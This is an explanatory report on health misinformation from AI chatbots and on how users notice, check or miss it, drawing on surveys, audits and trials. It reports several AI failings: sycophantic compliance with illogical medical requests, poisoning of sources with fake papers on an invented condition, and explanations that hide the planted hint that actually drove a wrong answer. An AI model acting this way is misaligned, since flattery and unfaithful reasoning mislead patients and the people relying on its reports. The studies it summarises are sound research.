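# How users check and contest health misinformation from chatbots, and when they fail to notice it

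## Health questions put to chatbots and the errors in the answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude are conversational programs that run on large language models, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The term also covers the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Many people now ask chatbots about health and nutrition, and some of the answers contain health misinformation, meaning health or nutrition claims that contradict the best current scientific evidence, regardless of intent. No clinician reads the answer before the user sees it, so catching mistakes is largely up to the user.

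### How many people ask, and what they ask

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for health vary with the wording of the question. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 49% used chatbots, and that 20% of all adults used them to get medical advice and 20% to get diet and fitness information. Four months later, Pew gave adults a list of eight specific health reasons for using chatbots, such as understanding lab results, and 34% picked at least one (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Use may have grown, but the list probably explains much of the difference, since a person who pastes in a blood test may not think of the explanation as medical advice.

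When KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, repeated a survey question in May 2026, 29% of adults said they used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that only 25% had used AI for health at all, based on a survey that Gallup and the non-profit West Health ran in late 2025. All of these surveys cover only the United States, and they may undercount use because someone who types a symptom into a search engine can read a chatbot's answer without having asked for one. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

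Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, Raynes and Maese found that the most common subject was nutrition or exercise, which 59% had asked about; 58% had asked about physical symptoms and 46% about the side effects of medication. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 25% of all adults had used a chatbot to work out the cause of symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. If a chatbot is wrong about whether someone should see a doctor, that person may never get a second opinion. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days.

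Users rate the answers higher for usefulness than for accuracy. In June 2026, 47% of chatbot health users called the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% called it not too or not at all helpful. Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026), based on a survey from October 2025, reports that 18% of users consider the answers highly accurate and 23% consider them not too or not at all accurate. By comparison, 65% of people who use health care providers rated the information from providers highly accurate. Among frequent chatbot users, 45% rated the information highly accurate, against 13% of those who used it sometimes or rarely. The survey doesn't show whether use builds trust or people who already trust chatbots use them more often.

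KFF (2026) found in February and March 2026 that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. In the Gallup survey, only 33% of recent users trusted it (4% strongly), 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34% distrusted it. Much of the difference is probably due to the scale, because Gallup offered a neutral answer, which a third of respondents chose.

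In KFF's May 2026 poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. Two years earlier, KFF found that 56% were not confident. None of the polls tested whether the confident respondents were right. The closest thing to evidence of users catching errors is in the Gallup survey, where 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out unsafe advice that users thought was safe.

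### How a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the question and the text so far, and selects a likely one. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text. Nicholas Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute in California, led an audit of five chatbots. He and his colleagues point out in BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* that the training text includes question-and-answer forums and social media, and that its scientific part is typically limited to publicly available articles, which make up only 30–50% of published studies.

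The likely continuation of a text is usually true where many reliable texts agree. It may be false on a rare condition, or on a subject where popular falsehoods outnumber careful accounts, but it will read just as smoothly. The same process produces references to articles that don't exist, with plausible authors and titles and the names of real journals. The wording of a question can also lead to errors, because companies train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time.

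Many chatbots can now search the web before answering. They use retrieval-augmented generation, which adds passages from outside sources to the text the model works from. This can supply information newer than the training data, and it usually gives users links to open. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reviews tests in which retrieval made medical answers more accurate and others in which the gain was marginal. Answers can still be wrong if the retrieved pages are unreliable or the model misstates them. Tiller and colleagues wrote that chatbots do not access real-time data by default, but this fits the products they tested in early 2025 better than current ones.

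The form of a chatbot's answer makes errors harder to see, because a wrong answer can still be clear, specific and apparently confident. In *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, Alon and Levkovich (2026) reviewed 27 studies of people who sought health information from these tools. They write that a conventional search leaves users to compare several sources that may conflict, whereas a chatbot gives one coherent answer and users' attention shifts to qualities like these within it.

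### The kinds of error a user may meet

The most obvious error is a false claim. One question in Tiller's audit was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. An answer that recommended a glass a day would be false, because raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria and there is no good evidence that it has special benefits. The question assumes these benefits exist, so a chatbot that suggests any amount for that purpose repeats the mistake.

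Fabricated advice is a claim, condition, study or reference that does not exist but that the chatbot presents as real. Cha reports that in 2024 researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania", attributed it to too much screen time, and put fake papers about it online. Within weeks, chatbots were mentioning it to users who described their symptoms. Users can look up a real disease to check a false claim about it, but a search for an invented one may turn up nothing, or only the fake papers.

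Chatbots can repeat advice that was once accepted but has since been withdrawn or revised. For years American paediatricians advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergy before the age of three. Current guidance recommends introducing peanut in the first year, because early exposure lowers the risk. If a chatbot repeats the old rule, many older web pages and many grandparents will confirm it.

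False balance means presenting a settled question as an open one. Tiller told Cha that Grok's answer on COVID vaccines had elements of false balance. The answer gave the impression of a live debate, although scientists broadly agree that vaccination lowers the risk of serious illness or death. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers* quotes the audit on "hedging language that provided false balance", which a reader may well mistake for fairness.

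An answer can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is true. A list of grapefruit's benefits that leaves out its interaction with some statins, which are common cholesterol-lowering drugs, is harmless to most readers but dangerous to a few. Omission may be the hardest of these errors to notice, because the answer contains no false statement and the reader has to know already that something is missing.

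### The BMJ Open audit

In April 2026, Tiller and six colleagues published in *BMJ Open* the most widely reported test of chatbots on subjects prone to misinformation. In February 2025 they had asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each, ten apiece on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Some questions were closed, with a limited set of possible answers and often a single correct one. Others were open-ended and typically called for a list. The researchers also asked for scientific references, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

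Two experts in each subject then rated the 250 answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. They looked at accuracy, completeness and false balance. An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm.

They judged 49.6% of the answers (124) problematic and 19.6% (49) highly so. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and closed questions produced the other nine. This matters for ordinary use because a person at home is more likely to ask which supplements help with recovery than to ask a yes-or-no question. The answers were best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Official guidance on vaccines and cancer is plentiful and consistent, which may explain part of the gap. The weak subjects include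 the one that users in the Gallup survey asked about most.

The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality. ScienceAlert reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. BMJ Group says 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, but that would leave only 20 such answers among the other four chatbots, so ScienceAlert's version is more plausible.

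The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The chatbots' reference lists had an average completeness score of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. The answers were written at a college graduate's reading level, which puts many lay readers at a disadvantage even before they try to judge accuracy.

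Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their audit may have overstated the problem, because they wrote prompts to push the models towards misinformation and chose subjects where it is common. The audit therefore does not show how often everyday answers are wrong. The companies have since replaced the models. According to Cha, Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on health training data for an update it released in April 2026.

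### Other accuracy tests

In autumn 2024, Mingole and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University ran a week-long campus competition in which 34 students and staff put 212 real or imagined health concerns to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3. Nine physicians scored the answers from 0 to 5 on several scales. By the researchers' thresholds, 76.2% of the answers were valid and 67.3% were not harmful. GPT-4o did best, with 84.6% valid.

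The ordinary questions are a likely reason these results look better than Tiller's, even though the models were slightly older. In this study, only one physician scored each answer, so the level of agreement between physicians is unknown, and a score of 3, "average", counted as valid. A $1,000 prize for the submissions with the highest harm ratings also gave participants a reason to look for bad answers.

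Tests on later models mostly report fewer serious errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026), a blinded comparison on patients' respiratory questions, rated 88.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers clinically acceptable, against 81.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.0% for Grok 4.1. Major factual errors appeared in 2.7%, 5.3% and 7.3% of answers respectively. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (November 2026) found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about wrist injuries. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none met the criterion for potential harm. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* (August 2026) tested five chatbots on hand, foot and mouth disease and found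 that between 5% and 15% of each one's answers were unsafe, but it asked each only 20 questions and found no significant difference between them.

None of these studies repeats Tiller's questions, so the drop from half to a tenth or a quarter reflects both better models and easier prompts. Questions about a single recognised illness leave less room for pseudoscience than questions about supplements or stem cells. Real users also describe their problems badly. Cha reports a study in *JAMA Network Open* that gave 21 models 29 textbook cases in 2025. The models were wrong 80% of the time when they had only limited early information, but performed well with more complete details.

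The reliability of chatbots' references has improved unevenly. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (August 2026) found that ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated 18.2% to 50.0% of its references and DeepSeek-V3.2 fabricated 10.0% to 58.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* (November 2026) included a query about the toxin aflatoxin. Of the 30 articles expected from each chatbot, 27 from ChatGPT, all 30 from Grok and 9 from Perplexity were valid.

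### The path of an error

A user who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may notice the problem, meaning they suspect an error just from reading the answer. A user who notices nothing may still check the answer by comparing it with a source outside the conversation or opening a source the chatbot cites, though the check may not find the error. A user who finds the error can contest the answer by disputing it in the conversation or reporting it. Researchers call it overreliance when a user accepts a chatbot's wrong answer.

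A simple formula ties the steps together. Let n be the share of users who notice the error unaided, c the share of the rest who check, and d the share of checks that find the error. The share of errors that users accept is then

(1 − n)(1 − c × d)

Suppose 100 users receive the same wrong answer, with illustrative values of n = 0.2, c = 0.5 and d = 0.6. Twenty notice the error. Half of the other 80 check the answer, and 60% of those 40 checks succeed, so another 24 people avoid the error. The remaining 56 accept it, 40 because they never checked and 16 because they checked and missed it. The formula gives the same result, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

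Checking reduces acceptance of the error only through the product of c, the share of users who check, and d, the share of checkers who notice the error, so persuading people to check achieves little if their checks fail. Even if all 80 users checked, 32 would still accept the error at d = 0.6. Raising the noticing rate by ten percentage points would lower the accepted share by 7 points, while raising the checking rate by ten points would lower it by 4.8.

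The formula treats the three quantities as independent averages, but they probably aren't independent. A user who knows the subject is probably better at both noticing and checking errors, and an invented disease is easier to expose than an omission. The formula also assumes that everyone who notices an error rejects it, though some will follow the advice anyway. It leaves out how often chatbots err. With the values above, 28% of all answers would be both wrong and accepted if half of answers were wrong, and 5.6% if one in ten were. Those percentages may not fall in proportion to the error rate, because people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them.

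The formula also ignores underreliance, which is rejecting a correct answer, so a user who disbelieved everything would score perfectly. It does not cover what happens after a user finds an error and contests it. The user may get the chatbot to correct the answer, or may be persuaded that the original was right.

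## Whether readers can tell wrong medical advice from right

Readers who don't check a medical answer against other sources can judge it only by its text and what they already know. Some researchers have tested how well people do this by asking them to rate answers of differing accuracy. Others have given people a medical problem and access to a chatbot, then scored their conclusions.

### Ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

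Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 anonymous patient questions and physicians' answers to them from HealthTap, an online service where registered physicians answer questions. They put the questions to GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes" (3 points), "maybe" (2) or "no" (1). Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high-accuracy, and the other 44% counted as low-accuracy.

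The researchers recruited 300 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and divided them among three experiments. Most were under 50. Each participant read ten question-and-answer pairs, drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the second experiment, participants did not know who had written the answers, and they imagined themselves as the patient when they said what they would do next. These are the average results for the 96 people who passed the screening, with every row after the first on a scale of 1 to 5:

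| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. More relevant to whether they noticed errors, they rated high-accuracy AI answers only slightly higher than low-accuracy ones, and the differences were not statistically significant on any of the three measures. They rejected 13% of low-accuracy answers as invalid, but also 5% of high-accuracy ones. If that 5% reflects general distrust, participants recognized only about 8% of the low-accuracy answers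 as wrong by reading them, well below the 20% used to illustrate the formula above.

Participants were about as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice. Shekar and colleagues call the low-accuracy advice potentially harmful, but their data don't show this, because the physicians rated accuracy, not harm. A physician's rating of "maybe" meant the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" scored 9 and counted as low-accuracy, although no physician had called it wrong.

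The physicians also knew they were grading AI answers. Later in the same study, six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who knew the source, marked the AI answers significantly lower. The grades that placed answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore be too harsh, and lay readers may have missed fewer real errors than the result suggests.

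In one question participants saw, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, which a lay reader could easily mistake for sensible caution.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. In the third experiment, each participant saw a randomly assigned label attributing the answers to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The doctor label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers from 4.10 to 4.55 but had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy ones.

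PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that doctors on such forums usually volunteer their answers and may not give their best work. Some of the answers contain typing errors. This weakens the comparison between doctors and AI, but not the one between accurate and inaccurate AI answers.

Other comparisons also find that lay people like chatbots' answers and judge them differently from experts. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that people often judged chatbot answers more complete or helpful than physicians', especially on general questions, while physicians matched or did better than chatbots on some specialised ones. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete descriptions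 like those people write when trying to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of its 94 answers correct, and agreement between the two groups was 34%.

### The Oxford trial

Rating an answer is easier than using one, because a person with symptoms has to describe them, read several suggestions and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this whole process in a randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They registered the design and analysis plan before collecting data.

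Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed which of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

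The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers counted a response as correct on conditions if it named at least one from the doctors' list.

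When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If chatbot users named one about a third of the time, the control group did so a little under half the time.

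Bean and colleagues tell readers in a public summary that they are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with chatbots. The trial supports this for identifying a condition but not for deciding what to do about it, where the groups did not differ significantly. Participants who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

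Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". His explanation fits the results on identifying conditions better than the results on judging urgency. Even a model given the complete scenario was wrong about urgency almost half the time, so a user who followed its advice perfectly would often have gone to the wrong place.

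### Where the correct answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The average of about 69% is some 26 percentage points lower than the 95% the models achieved when given the full scenario. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final response was at least another 34 points lower, so the larger drop came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition.

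The scoring may exaggerate both losses, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition. A model that lists several conditions has more chances to be right than a participant who names one, and participants named only 1.33 on average.

The models in the trial suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' judgment added very little. This is probably the trial's clearest evidence on whether participants noticed wrong suggestions, although some may have named conditions they had thought of themselves.

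To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later and nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain. The model suggested indigestion, The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which led the model to answer narrowly.

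The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia", and said little about the rest. One conversation included both a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number, though all the participants were in the UK.

GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants with the headache scenario. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to rest in a dark room and take painkillers. It advised the other, who had also written that the headache came on suddenly, to go to an emergency department. A reader who saw only one of the answers would not have noticed the difference, because rest is reasonable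 advice for a migraine.

One participant, working on a kidney stone scenario with Llama 3, steered the model away from an early misreading and reached the right conclusion. Another held back some information and used it to test the model's suggestions. Across the trial, participants were more confident on average when they chose the correct action, so they had some sense of when they were right.

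### What readers go by instead of accuracy

Lay readers often can't tell whether a medical claim is true, so they judge the answer by visible features such as its length, clarity and detail. In human writing, detail and correct terminology are rough evidence of knowledge, because a person who doesn't know a subject will usually struggle to produce them. But a language model writes false claims as smoothly as true ones, and it can give a wrong dose or recovery time that looks as precise as the right one.

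According to the review of physician-patient communication, chatbot answers tend to be longer than physicians' answers, and patients often appreciate the extra detail. But length can't explain the results of Shekar and colleagues, because the doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the accurate AI answers 44 and the inaccurate ones 40, and these differences were not significant.

Clarity probably mattered more there. Participants rated their understanding of the AI answers at 4.58 for accurate ones and 4.48 for inaccurate ones, against 3.97 for the doctors' answers. The three groups did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula, so the advantage of the AI answers, accurate and inaccurate alike, must have come from something the formula doesn't measure. Organisation and the absence of typing errors are plausible explanations.

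Medical vocabulary can mislead models as well as readers. In a *Lancet Digital Health* study described in Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, researchers tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, many containing false medical claims. The models accepted the false claims about 9% of the time when the wording was casual and 46% of the time when it was clinical, as in a hospital discharge note. According to Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, models judge whether a claim "sounds like something a trustworthy source would say". If a model's answer repeats a false claim in clinical language, the user may find it more convincing too.

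A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide to whether its medical advice is right. Omar told Live Science that a doctor who is unsure will pause, hedge or order another test, whereas a model gives a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Two participants in the Oxford transcripts seemed to treat the model as a person, and one justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A friendly tone may also affect trust.

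Many answers also give reasons, but these may not be what led the chatbot to its answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and those of ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. When an explanation left out the hint, a reader would have seen a medical argument for an answer that had probably come from the hint.

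Participants in both studies did a little better than guessing, and a reader who knows the subject can rely on more than these cues. Marvin Kopka, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, told Live Science that lay people cannot tell whether a chatbot has answered them correctly, which is a slightly stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### Objections and newer evidence

Both studies used people who weren't ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, told the newspaper that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. This could bias the results in either direction, because real patients can feel where the pain is and answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, but they may also be frightened. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to limit the risk to participants and acknowledge that these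 leave out the stress of a real emergency. Shekar and colleagues note that their participants had no emotional investment in the answers and may have been more comfortable with technology than the general public.

Paid participants may also put in less effort. The Oxford volunteers received £2.25 each, which gave them little reason to keep questioning a chatbot. But the control group had no stronger incentive and did better at naming conditions, so low effort can't easily explain the gap between the groups. It may explain part of the gap between participants and the models working alone.

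People in blind rating studies don't know that an AI wrote the answer, whereas chatbot users do. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* cites research in several fields in which people became more reserved about content once they knew an AI had produced it, so blind ratings may overstate how much users trust a chatbot. In Shekar's third experiment, though, accurate AI answers still averaged 4.10 out of 5 for trust when participants saw the AI label.

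The models in both studies are now out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had phased out the model in the Oxford trial, and that current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Better models should lose less information in conversation, but it is harder to predict from their own scores whether users will choose better among their suggestions. Bean and colleagues found that in several cases a model scored above 80% on related medical exam questions while its users scored below 20%. When they replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model, 60.7% of the simulated patients named a relevant condition, far more than the real participants did.

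Newer models are not always safer in use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, found that the rate of high-risk health conversations rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may bring more serious problems to better models, which would raise the rate without the advice getting worse.

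The largest follow-up with real symptoms is *SymptomAI* (2026), by Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a Gemini-based system in the Fitbit app. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information by asking follow-up questions or requiring a minimum number of turns. Physicians then checked whether the five conditions the system listed as most likely included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a health care provider.

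The versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-guided one. This supports the Oxford finding that missing information leads to worse answers, and suggests that a chatbot can recover much of that information by asking. But Breda and colleagues scored the system's list, not the condition users chose after reading it, so their results don't address the larger loss in the Oxford trial, where the right condition was on the screen and the user didn't choose it.

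## What a user's prior knowledge and beliefs do

A reader who doesn't check other sources will usually suspect a false sentence in a chatbot's answer only if it conflicts with something they already believe. Someone who has had type 1 diabetes for twenty years would probably question an answer that said to skip insulin on a day without food, knowing that the body needs some insulin even then and that going without can be fatal. Someone diagnosed last week, who has just learned that insulin goes with meals, may find the same advice sensible. But the experienced patient has little reason to ask. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes them less able to notice errors in the answers.

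Users' own accounts of catching errors fit this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, meaning content that a model makes up. Of these, 58% said the poor quality of the content gave it away, and 5% relied on intuition or common sense. Another 14% of participants weren't sure whether they had encountered any. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected", and no chatbot user can rule that out. The study did not focus on health, and participants could only describe errors they had caught.

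### Fifty real conversations

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, looked at what users did with errors in real conversations. They drew 50 conversations at random from PRISM, a public dataset from 2024 that combines a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries with conversations between participants and various language models. They spent up to 30 minutes checking each factual claim and treated it as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source in that time.

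Most of the conversations were about topics such as recipes, travel, feelings or politics. Only 12 answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Two of the errors concerned health: one answer understated how many women in the US die from pregnancy, and another misattributed a recommendation on daily sugar intake. Few users know such details, so most could not have recognized either error from memory. Many of the other errors were just as plausible, such as numbers that were slightly off or invented book titles credited to real authors. Some were false statistics that even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica repeat, so a user who checked might have found support for them.

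Users did not always notice when an answer was wrong. PRISM participants could compare answers from different models and pick the one they preferred, and two users picked the answer with the most errors. Yet truthfulness was the quality participants asked for most often in the survey, at 49%.

One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing and challenging the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe, received accurate answers and took them for propaganda. Both users judged the answers by what they already thought, but only the expert judged them correctly.

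The conversations are more useful as examples than as measurements, partly because the sample is very small. With 9 wrong answers out of 12, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%, and two health errors are too few to estimate a rate. The 30-minute limit may have caused some true but obscure claims to be counted as errors. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not report how many of the nine users noticed a mistake, and their appendices do not list the claims they checked. The models are also several generations old.

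### Knowledge and belief

A mistaken belief feels the same as knowledge to the person who holds it, so either can make a chatbot's answer seem wrong. The outcome depends on whether the user or the chatbot is right:

| What the user holds | The chatbot is wrong | The chatbot is right |
|---|---|---|
| A correct belief | Notices the error | Accepts good advice |
| The mistaken belief that the error repeats | Accepts the error | Doubts good advice |
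| No belief on the point | Has nothing to go by | Has nothing to go by |

A grandparent who learned decades ago to keep peanuts away from babies would accept outdated allergy advice from a chatbot and doubt up-to-date advice.

Let k be the share of users who know the right answer, m the share who hold the mistaken belief, and s the chance that a user doubts the chatbot when its answer conflicts with what they believe. The share of users who notice an error is then ks (n in the earlier formula), and the share who doubt a correct answer is ms. If k = 0.3, m = 0.2 and one answer in ten is wrong, then out of 1,000 answers users would rightly doubt 100 × 0.3 × s = 30s and wrongly doubt 900 × 0.2 × s = 180s. They would doubt six correct answers for each wrong one.

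These values are invented, but they show why telling people to be more sceptical is a poor remedy. It raises s, which increases both kinds of doubt in the same proportion, so the ratio improves only if more people know the right answer or fewer hold the wrong one. The calculation assumes that s is the same for both groups, but people who know a subject well may be quicker to speak up, or slower if they are aware of how much they don't know.

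Health claims can also seem more credible when they are familiar, even if they are false. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) gave 405 people, mostly women and many of them students, two true and two false health texts in Polish. One of the false texts claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated claims as more credible the less new they seemed, whether the claims were true (a correlation of −0.25 between novelty and credibility) or false (−0.14). This fits the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe statements they have heard before.

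These correlations are weak, and familiarity was still of some use as a guide, because the false claims also seemed newer to participants on average (4.54 on a 7-point scale, against 3.75 for the true ones). Participants rated the true texts as more credible than the false ones, by 0.99 points on a 5-point scale when the texts appeared as online articles but by only 0.53 when the same content appeared as a conversation with ChatGPT. They made less use of what they knew in the chat format. How often they used language models had no significant relation to how credible they found the false texts in that format.

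### Advice that matches expectations

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested how much people believe advice that fits their expectations. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then surveyed 1,502 US adults in July 2025. They told each participant that the advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Participants then read conversations in which a fictional person asked, among other things, whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol and whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort.

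Some participants read the advice most people would expect, which was to cut down on saturated fat and to seek emergency care immediately for chest discomfort. The others read counterintuitive advice that the researchers considered accurate. It endorsed full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates and recommended treating the chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

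Participants rated the credibility of the intuitive advice at 3.46 out of 5 on average and the counterintuitive advice at 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for diet. Participants were also more willing to say the person should follow the intuitive advice (3.40 out of 4, against 3.12). The source of the advice mattered about as much as whether it was intuitive. Advice from the human nurse scored 3.53 for credibility, against 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. Expectations had a similar effect whoever gave the advice, so people seem to use them in the same way to judge a chatbot's advice and a nurse's.

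Landrum and colleagues meant all the advice to be accurate, so their result is evidence of underreliance. They did not test clearly wrong advice. A false answer that matches expectations would probably gain credibility in the same way, but that is an inference from the experiment.

Some of the doubt may also have been reasonable. Experts disagree about full-fat dairy, and health campaigns teach people to treat chest pain as an emergency. A reader who hesitates when a chatbot attributes chest pain to reflux may be applying sound knowledge, especially since a needless trip to hospital is far less harmful than an untreated heart attack.

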